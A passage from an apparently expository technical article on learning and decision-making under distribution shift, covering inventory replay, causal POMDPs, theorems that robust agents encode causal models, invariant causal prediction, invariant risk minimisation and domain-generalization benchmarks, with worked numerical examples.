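The general formula of Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues does the same with more environments. For each action, it finds weights on the source environments that reproduce the target's distribution of the proxy, then applies these weights to the outcomes. Comparing patients who received the same action also accounts for the hidden variable's influence on who gets which dose. In simulations, their estimators compared favourably with estimators that ignore the hidden variable and with those that adjust for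 the proxy directly.

The method requires a proxy with at least as many values as the hidden variable, and at least that many sufficiently different source environments. If A and B had the same share of carriers, they would not determine a line. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues show that the target effect is in general impossible to determine without their condition. If the shares differed only slightly, small errors in the rates of positive tests would cause large errors in the predicted rewards. The relation between the proxy and the hidden variable must also be the same everywhere. If hospital C used a more sensitive skin test, the method would overestimate C's share of carriers.

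### Stock control when demand changes

Recomputing a policy is easiest when the intact mechanism is a matter of arithmetic. If a shop starts the day with stock Iₜ, receives an order Qₜ and faces demand Dₜ, and customers wait for anything that is missing, then

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ + Qₜ − Dₜ

*Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this equation as known, which leaves only the distribution of demand to learn. The problem is an *exogenous Markov decision process*, a sequence of decisions in which the uncertainty comes from an outside process that the actions don't affect. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) explains that the main advantage is being able to replay any recorded sequence of outside events under every policy, which gives an unbiased estimate of how each policy would have done.

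Suppose each leftover unit costs 1 per day and each missing unit costs 3. Orders arrive immediately, and the policy is to restock to a fixed level every morning. Demand over five days is 4, 6, 5, 9 and 6. Then a competitor closes, and demand over the next five days is 9, 11, 10, 14 and 11. The table shows the total cost of three restocking levels.

| Restock to | First five days | Next five days |
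|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 75 |
| 9 | 15 | 30 |
| 11 | 25 | 12 |

The shop can calculate every entry even if it has tried only one stock level. A flat regression of cost on stock level, fitted to the first five days, would still give 6 as the best level.

In practice the shop does not know when demand has changed. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio, 2026) proposes an algorithm that replays demand under many stock levels and compares each level's average cost in different periods. When a difference is too large to be chance, the algorithm discards the old demand data and starts again with the same stock equation.

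They prove that if demand has S stable stretches over T days, no algorithm can guarantee total regret that grows more slowly than √(ST). Their algorithm achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, without knowing S. Four stretches therefore lead to about twice the regret of one. Some of this regret is unavoidable even with a perfect stock equation, because every change in demand requires new data.

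Detecting a change in demand is harder when customers leave instead of waiting, because the shop then records sales, not demand. If it stocks 6 units and sells out every day, demand might be 6 or 11. Replaying the data can show how lower stock levels would have performed, but not higher ones, so the algorithm occasionally stocks the maximum to check for a rise in demand. If orders also take time to arrive, these checks interrupt the data needed to estimate costs. Amiri and colleagues use a different test for that case, with a weaker guarantee: the bound on regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

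Replay also requires the shift to be exogenous. If customers who find empty shelves never come back, today's orders affect tomorrow's demand, and the recorded demand is no longer a fair test of other policies. Many problems lack a known equation like the one for stock, so a planner has to learn the dynamics from data, which adds errors.

### Planning before the shift is known

A decision-maker who cannot yet tell whether a mechanism has changed can weigh each possibility by its probability. Let p be the probability that the drug has weakened in the new population. The expected net benefit of treating is 0.15(1 − p) − 0.10p, so doctors should treat if p is below 0.6.

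Evidence quickly changes this probability. If p is 0.5 and the next treated patient lacks the enzyme, p rises to 0.78 and doctors should stop treating. If the patient has the enzyme, p falls to 0.27. Treating therefore also provides information. At p = 0.65, treating one more patient has an expected loss of 0.0125, but the enzyme test that follows is worth 0.0225 for each later patient, so it makes sense even if only one other patient will follow.

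*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) extends this reasoning to long sequences of decisions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the full state of its surroundings. The agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. In a causal POMDP, the rule for how the state changes is a product of mechanisms, one per variable, and a shift replaces some of them. One example in the paper is a delivery rover that moves to a place with different friction or visibility.

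If the shift is known, the planner substitutes the new mechanism and solves an ordinary POMDP. If the shift is unknown, the agent keeps a joint belief over states and shifts, and updates both with each observation. The belief must be joint because a single observation can have several explanations. For example, a rover that has moved less far than expected may have started further back, or the ground may be more slippery.

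Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, even with this extra uncertainty, the best achievable value in a causal POMDP over any finite number of steps consists of linear pieces, one for each plan that is best for some beliefs. In the drug example, the value of treating is a straight line in p and the value of not treating is always 0, so the best value follows whichever line is higher, with a kink at p = 0.6. Standard planning methods rely on this property, so existing solvers can handle unknown shifts, although the problem becomes larger. With 100 states and 10 possible shifts, a solver must track 1,000 combinations.

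The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how well such an agent would plan in practice. Small errors in the stored mechanisms need not be serious, since an approximate causal model is enough for low regret, but some shifts cannot be identified from the available data. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a fair coin that lands heads 75% of the time after someone has altered it. The alteration might turn half of all tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into a head and half of all heads into tails. Both explanations fit, but if the same alteration were made to a coin that used to land heads 90% of the time, it would land heads 95% of the time under the first explanation and 55% under the second.

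The agent also needs a list of possible shifts and a starting probability for each. If the true shift is not on the list, the agent cannot discover it from the data and will settle on whichever listed shift fits best.

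## Whether robust decisions require a causal model

A causal model lets a decision-maker recompute a policy after a shift. Richens and Everitt prove that, in a broad class of decision problems, any agent whose regret stays low under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, whatever its architecture or training. This result applies even to large flat networks, although Richens and Everitt acknowledge that deep learning exploits many regularities besides causal structure. Transport formulas cannot show that a causal model is necessary because, unlike this proof, they start from a causal graph.

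The idea predates the proof. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". As Richens and Everitt point out, the theorem is weaker than its title. It shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. A regulator that does the same thing in every state is also such a function, but it doesn't model the system.

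### The theorems

Consider an agent that bets on a yes-or-no variable Y and wins 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Normally P(Y = 1) = 0.3. A shift forces Y to 1 in a fraction q of cases and leaves it alone in the rest, so that

P(Y = 1) = q + (1 − q) × 0.3

An agent that knows both q and the 0.3 always makes the better bet. For any q, its regret is at most 0.014 if it believes the 0.3 is 0.31, and at most 0.029 if it believes it is 0.32. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that if every probability in a causal model is within a small ε of the truth, the regret of a policy computed from the model grows at most in proportion to ε. This is true for any reward that depends on the modelled variables and for any soft intervention.

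The converse, from low regret to a causal model, needs more assumptions:

- Each variable has a finite number of possible values.
- The set of variables includes all their common causes, although the agent need not observe every variable.
- The agent makes one decision, and whoever reconstructs the model knows the variables and the reward function.
- The decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the reward.
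- Some change in the distribution of the variables changes the best policy.
- The agent knows what the shift is, and its regret is at most δ after every mixture of *local interventions*, including those that hide some of its inputs.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions.

A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, such as setting it to 1, adding 5 to it, or swapping yes and no. A mixture applies one of several such changes at random. Richens and Everitt use these shifts because they make sense under any causal graph. By contrast, a general soft intervention might make Y depend on X, which is impossible if Y causes X.

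Under these assumptions, the agent's policies determine the graph and the mechanisms of all variables upstream of the reward, including hidden ones. If regret is zero, the reconstruction is exact. For small δ, the error in each probability grows at most in proportion to δ, and the reconstructed graph may lack some weak causal links but contains no false ones.

The exceptions are environments in which some variable never matters for the decision. Suppose X changes only the spread of Y, and the reward depends only on Y's average. The best decision is then the same whatever X does, so we can't learn anything about X from any policy. Such cases require an exact coincidence, and drawing an environment's parameters at random from a smooth distribution would produce one with probability zero.

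### Recovering the model from bets

The proof reconstructs the model by watching when the agent changes its mind. In the betting example, nobody needs to observe Y. The agent bets on 0 when q is small and on 1 when q is large, and it switches at q = 0.286. At that point the two bets must be equally good, so an observer who does not know p = P(Y = 1) can solve

q + (1 − q)p = 0.5

and get p = 0.3. To find the switching point, the observer can draw q uniformly at random many times. The agent will bet on 0 in about 28.6% of the draws.

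Repeating this after setting another variable reveals the direction of causation. Suppose X is 1 in half of all cases, and Y is 1 in 30% of the cases where X = 0 and 90% of those where X = 1, so Y is 1 in 60% of cases overall. These data fit both a model in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X, but the agent's bets differ between the two. When Y = 1 is already the more likely value, the observer forces Y to 0 instead of 1.

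| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| X set to 0: P(Y = 1) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| X set to 0: bet switches when the shift forces | Y to 1 in 28.6% of cases | Y to 0 in 16.7% of cases |
| X set to 1: P(Y = 1) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| X set to 1: bet switches when the shift forces | Y to 0 in 44.4% of cases | Y to 0 in 16.7% of cases |

If the switching point depends on the value of X, X is a cause of Y. The general proof then works backwards from the reward. Once the observer knows how X affects Y, they can also use bets on Y to learn how a third variable Z affects X. For example, if the observer infers from the bets that Y = 1 has a probability of 0.42 when Z is set to 1, then X = 1 must have a probability of 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

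An observer can estimate p less precisely if the agent has some regret. If the agent can lose up to 0.05 per bet relative to the best choice, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.25 and q = 0.32, and the observer's estimate of p may be anything from 0.26 to 0.33. The observer could not detect an effect that moved p from 0.30 to 0.32.

Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated an agent that chose at random whenever both decisions satisfied the regret bound. Even with a bound of 30% of the difference in expected reward between the two decisions, the method found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the simulated agent computed its decisions from the true model, the experiment shows that one can extract a causal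 model from a robust agent, but not that ordinary training produces such agents.

### What follows for flat regression

Flat regression always gives the same action for the same features, so it cannot adapt when a shift changes the best action for them. A neural network that also takes a description of the shift as input can adapt. If its actions are good under every mixture of local interventions, it contains the same information as a causal model.

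The theorem therefore concerns the information that any robust learner must have, and does not favor one architecture over another. Data from a single environment generally cannot supply that information, as with the rival model in the bandit. In the example with X and Y, a flat regression that has learned the probabilities perfectly will bet that Y = 0 whenever it sees X = 0. If someone sets X to 0 in every case, that bet wins 70% of the time if X causes Y, but only 40% of the time if Y causes X, because setting X then has no effect on Y.

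No learner with only these data can do well in both cases. The best compromise is to bet on 0 two thirds of the time, which has a regret of 0.13 whichever way the causation runs. Someone who builds an explicit causal model from the same data faces the same limit unless they know the direction of causation from another source. Even unlabelled data from another environment can help. If someone changes how often Y occurs and the distribution of X changes too, then Y is a cause of X.

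### How many shifts the agent must handle

Few decision-makers need to handle every mixture of local interventions on every variable. Such mixtures can produce any joint distribution of the variables. An agent that faces fewer shifts can manage with less knowledge. If the betting agent faces only q = 0 and q = 0.5, betting on 0 at q = 0 and on 1 at q = 0.5 is right for any p below 0.5. If it must also bet correctly at q = 0.2 and q = 0.3, its bets show that p is between 0.286 and 0.375.

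In the dosing example, a doctor who expects only the share of carriers to change needs to know only that the reduced dose is better once more than 37.5% of patients are carriers. A doctor who is told the share and applies this threshold has no regret in any hospital, but can't work out from the threshold how well either group does on either dose. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts have still learned some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

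The theorem also implies little about decision-makers who accept moderate regret in exchange for a good worst case. The X₂ rule in the numerical bandit, for example, keeps its regret bounded without any estimate of g.

### Knowing what has changed

Assuming that the agent knows exactly which shift has occurred does not weaken the necessity result, even though the assumption may seem unrealistic. Whatever an agent must know to handle known shifts, it must also know to handle unknown ones, because an agent that does well without a description of the shift would do equally well if it received one and ignored it. The assumption matters much more for the converse claim, that an agent with a causal model can achieve low regret. For example, someone who knows that p = 0.3 but knows nothing about q cannot tell which bet is better.

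Whether an agent needs a causal model also depends on how the shift is described. It needs one only when it learns which mechanism changed and has to derive the consequences. For example, if it learns that something now forces Y to 1 in 30% of cases, it has to combine this with the original probability that Y = 1, which was 0.3, to get the new probability of 0.51. An agent that is simply told the new probability can bet correctly without knowing anything about causes.

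Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To decide well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases relate to their symptoms. A doctor who had time to experiment could instead find good decisions by trial and error. If this doctor eventually adapted to every possible ward, the resulting policies would together still determine the causal model. But much of the information would have come from outcomes in the new wards, and the doctor would not have needed it on arrival. Retraining can therefore replace a causal model where outcomes arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm.

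### Decisions that affect the environment

The theorem covers the dosing table because the dose does not change who carries the variant, but it does not cover the drug that works through an enzyme, because the drug changes the enzyme, which affects recovery. Ceriscioli (2026) argues in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* that excluding such *mediated* decisions leaves only a very limited set of tasks. Richens and Everitt expected that the exclusion mainly simplified their proofs.

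Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that agents that adapt to shifts must have learned a causal model in mediated tasks too. They described their reconstruction algorithm earlier, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. Its main example is a bet with the same probabilities as above, 0.3 and 0.9, but the agent's decision also influences X. When the observer sets X, the decision no longer affects it, so the same calculation works.

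This earlier version of the algorithm requires more than the original theorem does. The agent must be exactly optimal, not just nearly so. The observer must already know which variables the decision affects directly, and by what mechanisms, so the algorithm does not recover the direct effects of the agent's actions. There must also be no single decision that is best for every combination of values of the reward's other direct causes. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

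The enzyme example violates the theorem's condition that no single decision is always best. If treatment would not change whether a patient recovers, not treating is better because it avoids the side effects. In the old population, the drug's benefit is 0.35, against side effects that count for 0.2. If a shift removes the enzyme from a fraction q of all patients, treated or not, the benefit falls to 0.35 × (1 − q), and doctors should stop treating once q exceeds 0.43. Besides the weight of the side effects, the only number they need is the 0.35. Every other local intervention on the enzyme or on recovery also only shrinks the 0.35, cancels it or reverses its sign.

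A doctor could thus decide optimally under every mixture of local interventions while knowing only the overall effect from a randomised trial, which is what flat regression estimates. This depends on the side effects being equally bad for patients who recover and patients who don't. That would be a mathematical coincidence, but people often make this kind of assumption in practice. The shift in the earlier example was of a different kind, because it reduced the enzyme only in treated patients. Adapting to it requires knowing separately how much the enzyme raises recovery.

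Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the algorithm to sequences of decisions, by reconstructing the mechanisms that link one time step to the next. If these mechanisms change over time, two steps are not enough to reconstruct them. In their example, an agent controls a farm's irrigation. On two consecutive days of the rainy season, irrigation has no effect because the soil is already saturated, so a model reconstructed from those days would wrongly imply that irrigation never has an effect.

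When several agents share an environment, one robust agent can be enough to recover the model and compute the best policies for the others. Ceriscioli still lists suboptimal agents as an open problem, along with which assumptions make reconstruction possible.

### New goals in the same environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. Its policy then determines each transition probability P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another,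 with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 when n = 101 and at most 0.007 when n = 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences.

As in the betting example, the proof relies on the agent's choices between two alternatives. Suppose an agent will repeat an action 100 times and must commit in advance to either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes". If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, the agent will change its choice when k is near 30. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without having learned anything about the transition probabilities.

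They also trained agents on random exploration of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem assumed a deterministic agent that sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, which means an agent cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising its actions. The paper also proves the result for less capable agents.

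These results concern new goals, but adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge, as Richens and colleagues conclude. Suppose an action changes two variables in the same step, and one of them causes the other. To plan for any goal, the agent only needs the probability of each combination of their values, which a flat network can estimate without information about which variable is the cause. The causal direction matters once an outside shift changes one of the two mechanisms.

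### Implicit and explicit causal models

Richens and Everitt call a robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who can answer a causal question from the model can also answer it from the policy. This does not imply that the agent stores a causal model. For example, a reader can recover the number 0.3 from a lookup table of the best bet for each value of q, because the entries change at q = 0.286, but looking up a bet does not involve 0.3. Richens and colleagues likewise note that their theorem shows the policy encodes a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses this model to plan.

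Researchers can look for a model inside a network directly. Richens and Everitt discuss a study by Li and colleagues (2022) of a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers edited it, the network's predictions changed to match the new position, even for positions unlike those in training. Richens and colleagues caution that this kind of test can be circular, because expecting a network to respond correctly to such edits comes close to assuming that it has a causal model.

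Reconstructing a model from behaviour does not require access to a network's internals, but it can underestimate what the network has learned. If an agent has a good model but makes mistakes in planning, it will choose badly, and its choices will reveal little about the model.

An explicit model is also easier to correct. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.4, someone with an explicit model changes one number and recomputes the bets, while someone with the lookup table has to change every entry between q = 0.167 and q = 0.286. A neural network that has only learned the bets may have no single number to change, so it would need retraining unless its inputs can already describe the new shift.

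## Finding stable relations from several environments

The third premise was that a learner can tell the mechanisms that change from those that stay the same. Data from a single environment rarely allow this. Suppose that in hospital A, salt intake X₁ has variance 1 in suitable units, and blood pressure Y equals X₁ plus independent noise with variance 1. If X₁ and the noise are normally distributed, a model in which Y causes X₁ fits equally well. In that model, Y has variance 2, and X₁ equals Y/2 plus independent noise with variance 1/2. More generally, as Garg and colleagues note, purely observational data usually narrow the causal graph down only to a class of graphs that fit equally well.

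A second environment can distinguish the two models. In hospital B, diets vary more, so X₁ has a variance of 4. The slope of Y on X₁ is still 1, but the slope of X₁ on Y has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. This shift changed one mechanism if salt affects blood pressure, but both if blood pressure affects salt intake. The data therefore favour salt as the cause, if shifts usually change few mechanisms.

### Invariant causal prediction

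Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure for finding the direct causes of an outcome:

1. For every subset of the recorded features, including the empty one, test whether the regression of the outcome on that subset is the same in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report the features that all the kept subsets have in common.

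A quick version of this test works like the earlier test for policies, but it needs no resampling and compares the variance of the regression's errors between environments as well as their average.

A third variable, X₂, illustrates the procedure. It is the reading of a home blood pressure monitor and equals Y plus noise. The noise has a variance of 1 in hospitals A and B. Hospital C has the same diets as A but worse monitors, with a noise variance of 4. The table gives the best regression weights in each hospital, with the error variance in brackets.

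| Features used | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.00) | (5.00) | (2.00) |
| X₁ | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| X₂ | 0.67 (0.67) | 0.83 (0.83) | 0.33 (1.33) |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.50, 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50, 0.50 (0.50) | 0.80, 0.20 (0.80) |

Only the regression on X₁ alone is the same in all three hospitals, so the procedure reports salt intake as a cause. Without hospital C, the regression on X₁ and X₂ together would also pass, but the two passing subsets share only X₁, so the answer would still be right. Without hospital B, blood pressure would have the same distribution in both remaining hospitals, so the empty subset would pass and the procedure would report no causes.

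Peters and colleagues prove that if the test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every reported feature is a direct cause. The set of true causes passes the test with at least that probability. Whenever it passes, the features common to all passing subsets are true causes, even if the test makes mistakes about other subsets. The guarantee requires that the outcome's mechanism is the same in every environment and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes. It doesn't limit how many causes the procedure misses.

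Testing every subset quickly comes to require a lot of computation. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that even deciding whether any useful linear regression is stable across two environments is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem unless P = NP. Fitting a flat regression to the same data takes only routine arithmetic.

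Sample size matters too. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, simulated five environments with 1,000 features, four of which were direct causes. At a sample size of 2,000, a linear version of invariant causal prediction found half of the causes on average, with no false positives. Lasso, a form of flat regression that drops weak predictors, found all four causes but also selected six other features. Patel ran each simulation only eight times, so the averages are rough.

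### Direct causes or the most predictive stable set

The direct causes are usually not the only stable set. Patel proves that, if the environments are varied enough, a set is stable exactly when it contains all the direct causes and none of the outcome's effects. The direct causes are the smallest such set. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) calls the stable set that predicts best the *stable blanket*. This set can be larger than the set of direct causes. The paper also shows how to average the predictions of several sets that are both stable and predictive, so that the result depends less on the choice of any one set.

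The set a decision-maker wants depends on what they can change. Someone looking for a way to lower blood pressure needs to know its causes, because cutting salt may work and adjusting the monitor won't. Someone who only reads the features to choose a treatment wants the most predictive stable set, whether or not its members are causes. If monitors were equally accurate everywhere, this person should use the monitor's reading, because it would reduce the error variance from 1 to 0.5. The central laboratory's reading of a hidden variable was useful to a policy for the same reason.

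But the larger set is riskier. A rule learned from hospitals A and B uses the average of X₁ and X₂ as its prediction, and its error variance is (1 + t)/4, where t is the variance of the monitor noise. In hospital C this is 1.25, worse than using salt intake alone. Tests can easily miss this problem. In another of Patel's simulations, the best-behaved test rejected every set that left out a direct cause, but rejected sets that included an unstable effect of the outcome only 28% of the time. This hardly matters for finding the smallest stable set, but someone looking for the most predictive one would often keep the unstable feature.

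Dropping every unstable feature can also be too cautious. Gu and colleagues give the example of telling cows from camels in photos, where the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. A strict search for stability discards the background, although it would help in any new environment where the match is above 50%. Their alternative is to minimise

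pooled squared error + γ Σⱼ wⱼ |βⱼ|

where βⱼ is the weight on feature j, and wⱼ is larger the more predictions might vary across environments if feature j is included. At γ = 0 this is flat regression. Under their conditions a large enough γ gives the causal solution, and values in between keep features that are only slightly unstable. Someone still has to choose γ, which amounts to judging how far the next environment may differ from the old ones.

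### Learning a stable representation

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful features. A photo is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel is a stable sign of a camel. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the features and checking their stability at the same time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a *representation* Φ, which turns an input into new features, and a classifier w that predicts the outcome from those features. With Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is to

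minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on Φ in every training environment.

If Φ kept the background of a photo, the best classifier would rely on the background more in an environment where it matches the label 95% of the time than in one where it matches 70% of the time. No single w would be best in both environments, so Φ has to discard the background.

This problem is hard to solve directly because checking each candidate Φ means solving another optimisation problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let Φ make the whole prediction, multiply it by a number w fixed at 1, and minimise

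Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero in an environment if scaling the predictions up or down slightly would not improve them there. The weight λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. For example, predicting blood pressure with the average of X₁ and X₂ has no penalty in hospitals A and B. In hospital C, shrinking those predictions by a third would make them more accurate. The slope of the squared error there is 1.5, so the penalty is 2.25λ. Predicting with X₁ alone has no penalty in any of the three hospitals.

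IRM can succeed where invariant causal prediction returns no variables. With data from only hospitals A and C, solving the linear version exactly with a very large λ gives a predictor that uses X₁, because IRM selects the most accurate stable predictor instead of the variables shared by all stable sets. IRM also tolerates outcome noise that varies between environments, since it requires only that the best prediction be the same in each. However, it is not guaranteed to exclude false causes. With data from A and B, it would choose the average of X₁ and X₂, which fails in C.

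### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM on data where some features have a stable relation to the label and others have a relation that differs between environments. When the observations are a linear mixture of these features and data are unlimited, the best IRM solution relies only on stable features if and only if there are more training environments than unstable features.

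For example, suppose two features of a photo's background, sandiness and brightness, vary independently with the same spread in every country. In one country camel photos score 1 point higher than cow photos on sandiness and 3 points higher on brightness. In another country the differences are 3 and 1. Neither feature is stable, but their sum looks stable because it is 4 points higher for camels in both countries. The sum also improves accuracy in training, so IRM will use it. In a new country where camel photos score 3 points lower on sandiness and 1 point higher on brightness, the sum is 2 points lower for camels, so it favors the wrong animal. A third training country would usually reveal that the sum is unstable, because two features rarely have a combination that differs by the same amount in three countries.

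Photos can have hundreds of unstable features, but few data sets have that many environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that with too few environments, a predictor that ignores the stable features can satisfy IRM's condition and be more accurate in training than the best stable predictor.

For nonlinear networks, even having more environments than unstable features may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on nearly all the training data, but relies on unstable features for inputs far from those data. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of unstable features grows, so it scores almost the same under IRM as a stable predictor. It is wrong almost every time in a distant environment where the unstable relations have reversed strongly enough. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find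 it. The problem would disappear if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones, but then ordinary training on pooled data should do just as well.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, in even simpler problems, the practical version of IRM can miss an obvious stable relation despite unlimited data, and do worse in new environments than ordinary training. Limited data make these failures worse. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 features, a linear version of IRM selected four features in each run, and none was a cause.

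Fewer environments can suffice when the relevant variables are recorded. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) proves that two additional environments, in which the noise changes but the equations stay the same, can be enough to determine the whole graph of a nonlinear causal model, however many variables it has. When the variables are hidden behind an unknown mixing process, results usually require more environments as the number of variables grows. Garg and colleagues caution that most results on learning hidden causal variables assume unlimited data and shifts that each completely replace a single mechanism, and real data rarely meet either condition.

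### The 2020 benchmark study

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for doing well in unseen environments, but had tested them under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including IRM and ordinary training on pooled data, on seven collections of images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the others. For each method they tried 20 random combinations of settings and chose among them in three ways. They ran everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

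No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. When they chose them using held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. They credit ordinary training's strong results to careful tuning, a larger network and varied versions of the training images, and add that rival methods might also gain from these techniques.

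The result is limited evidence against stable features because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, the environment in six of the seven collections changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. Pooling the data is already a good strategy under this kind of shift, called covariate shift. The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each environment. The table gives the accuracy on Colored MNIST in per cent.

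| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Training environments left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Cases from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM was clearly better only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled data from the test environment. A decision-maker facing a new environment does not have such data. Choosing λ well requires knowing how much to rely on colour, but models that use colour perform better in the training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

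Choosing settings was still difficult in later work. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) reports that choosing settings by accuracy on a held-out training environment missed models that did better in the test environment. This problem affected every method that tried to correct for differences between environments, but it affected standard training much less. Flat regression therefore has a practical advantage, because it has no stability setting to choose.

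*Moment Alignment* (2025) still reports results with settings chosen using data from the test environment, on the grounds that few people would deploy a model without first checking it on some local cases. That is reasonable, but a decision-maker could also use those cases to update a causal model, as in the numerical bandit.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, offer another explanation for the disappointing results. To do well everywhere, a representation must keep all the input's information about the stable causes. Methods that force different environments to look alike may discard some of it. For example, if one hospital has older patients than another, a representation that makes the two groups indistinguishable loses information about age, even if age affects the outcome in the same way in both. They note that *ensembles*, which combine several trained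 networks, have outperformed ordinary training by a large margin, and argue that combining networks helps to preserve this information.

### What the training environments must be like

The training environments must differ in both the causes of the outcome and any unstable features. If the causes barely vary, the search finds too few of them. When Patel removed this variation from the simulations, the procedure reported almost nothing, and the overlap between the reported and true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an unstable feature behaves the same way in all the training environments, the search may keep it, as probably happened with the planted predictor in the warfarin study.

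Variation in a cause must also change the outcome for the procedure to detect that cause. Peters and colleagues describe two causes whose effects cancel because when one rises, the other tends to fall by the same amount. Fixing either cause at its average can then leave the distribution of the outcome unchanged, so the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test and the procedure identifies no causes. Similarly, if every hospital gives a drug at doses above the point where its effect levels off, comparing the hospitals cannot show that the dose matters.

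Very large differences between environments cause another problem. If one hospital treats only children and another only adults, there are no patients of the same age to compare, and a small error in the regression curve can look like a difference between the hospitals. Patel tried two natural tests under strong shifts, with linear relations and a target error rate of 5%. The tests wrongly rejected the true causes in 49% and 100% of runs. The environments therefore need to differ enough to expose unstable relations but still have comparable cases.

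A decision-maker can sometimes create environments by splitting existing data. Peters and colleagues show that this is safe if the split depends on something the outcome does not affect, such as the year of admission. Splitting patients by whether they later returned to hospital could make the true causes look unstable, because the outcome influences who returns. Even a safe split may not help if the groups do not differ in the relevant mechanisms.

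For the same reason, the number of environments is a poor measure of how informative they are. A hospital that plans to change laboratories would learn little about the stability of a laboratory reading from ten hospitals that use its current laboratory. It could learn more from one hospital that uses a different laboratory, provided that the two hospitals treat comparable patients.

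## Learned causal models in planning experiments

Ceriscioli and Mohan's causal POMDPs assume known mechanisms. A planner often has to learn the mechanisms from data, and errors in learning could cancel the benefit of keeping them separate. Several experiments from 2026 compare learned causal models with unstructured networks. The causal models do better in some of them, depending on which variables the model uses and what the training data cover. Only some of the experiments involve an exogenous shift.

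### One network per variable

A *forward model* predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. A planner can apply the model repeatedly to simulate each action it is considering, then choose the action with the best simulated result. An unstructured forward model is a flat regression in which one network predicts the whole next state from the whole current state and the action.

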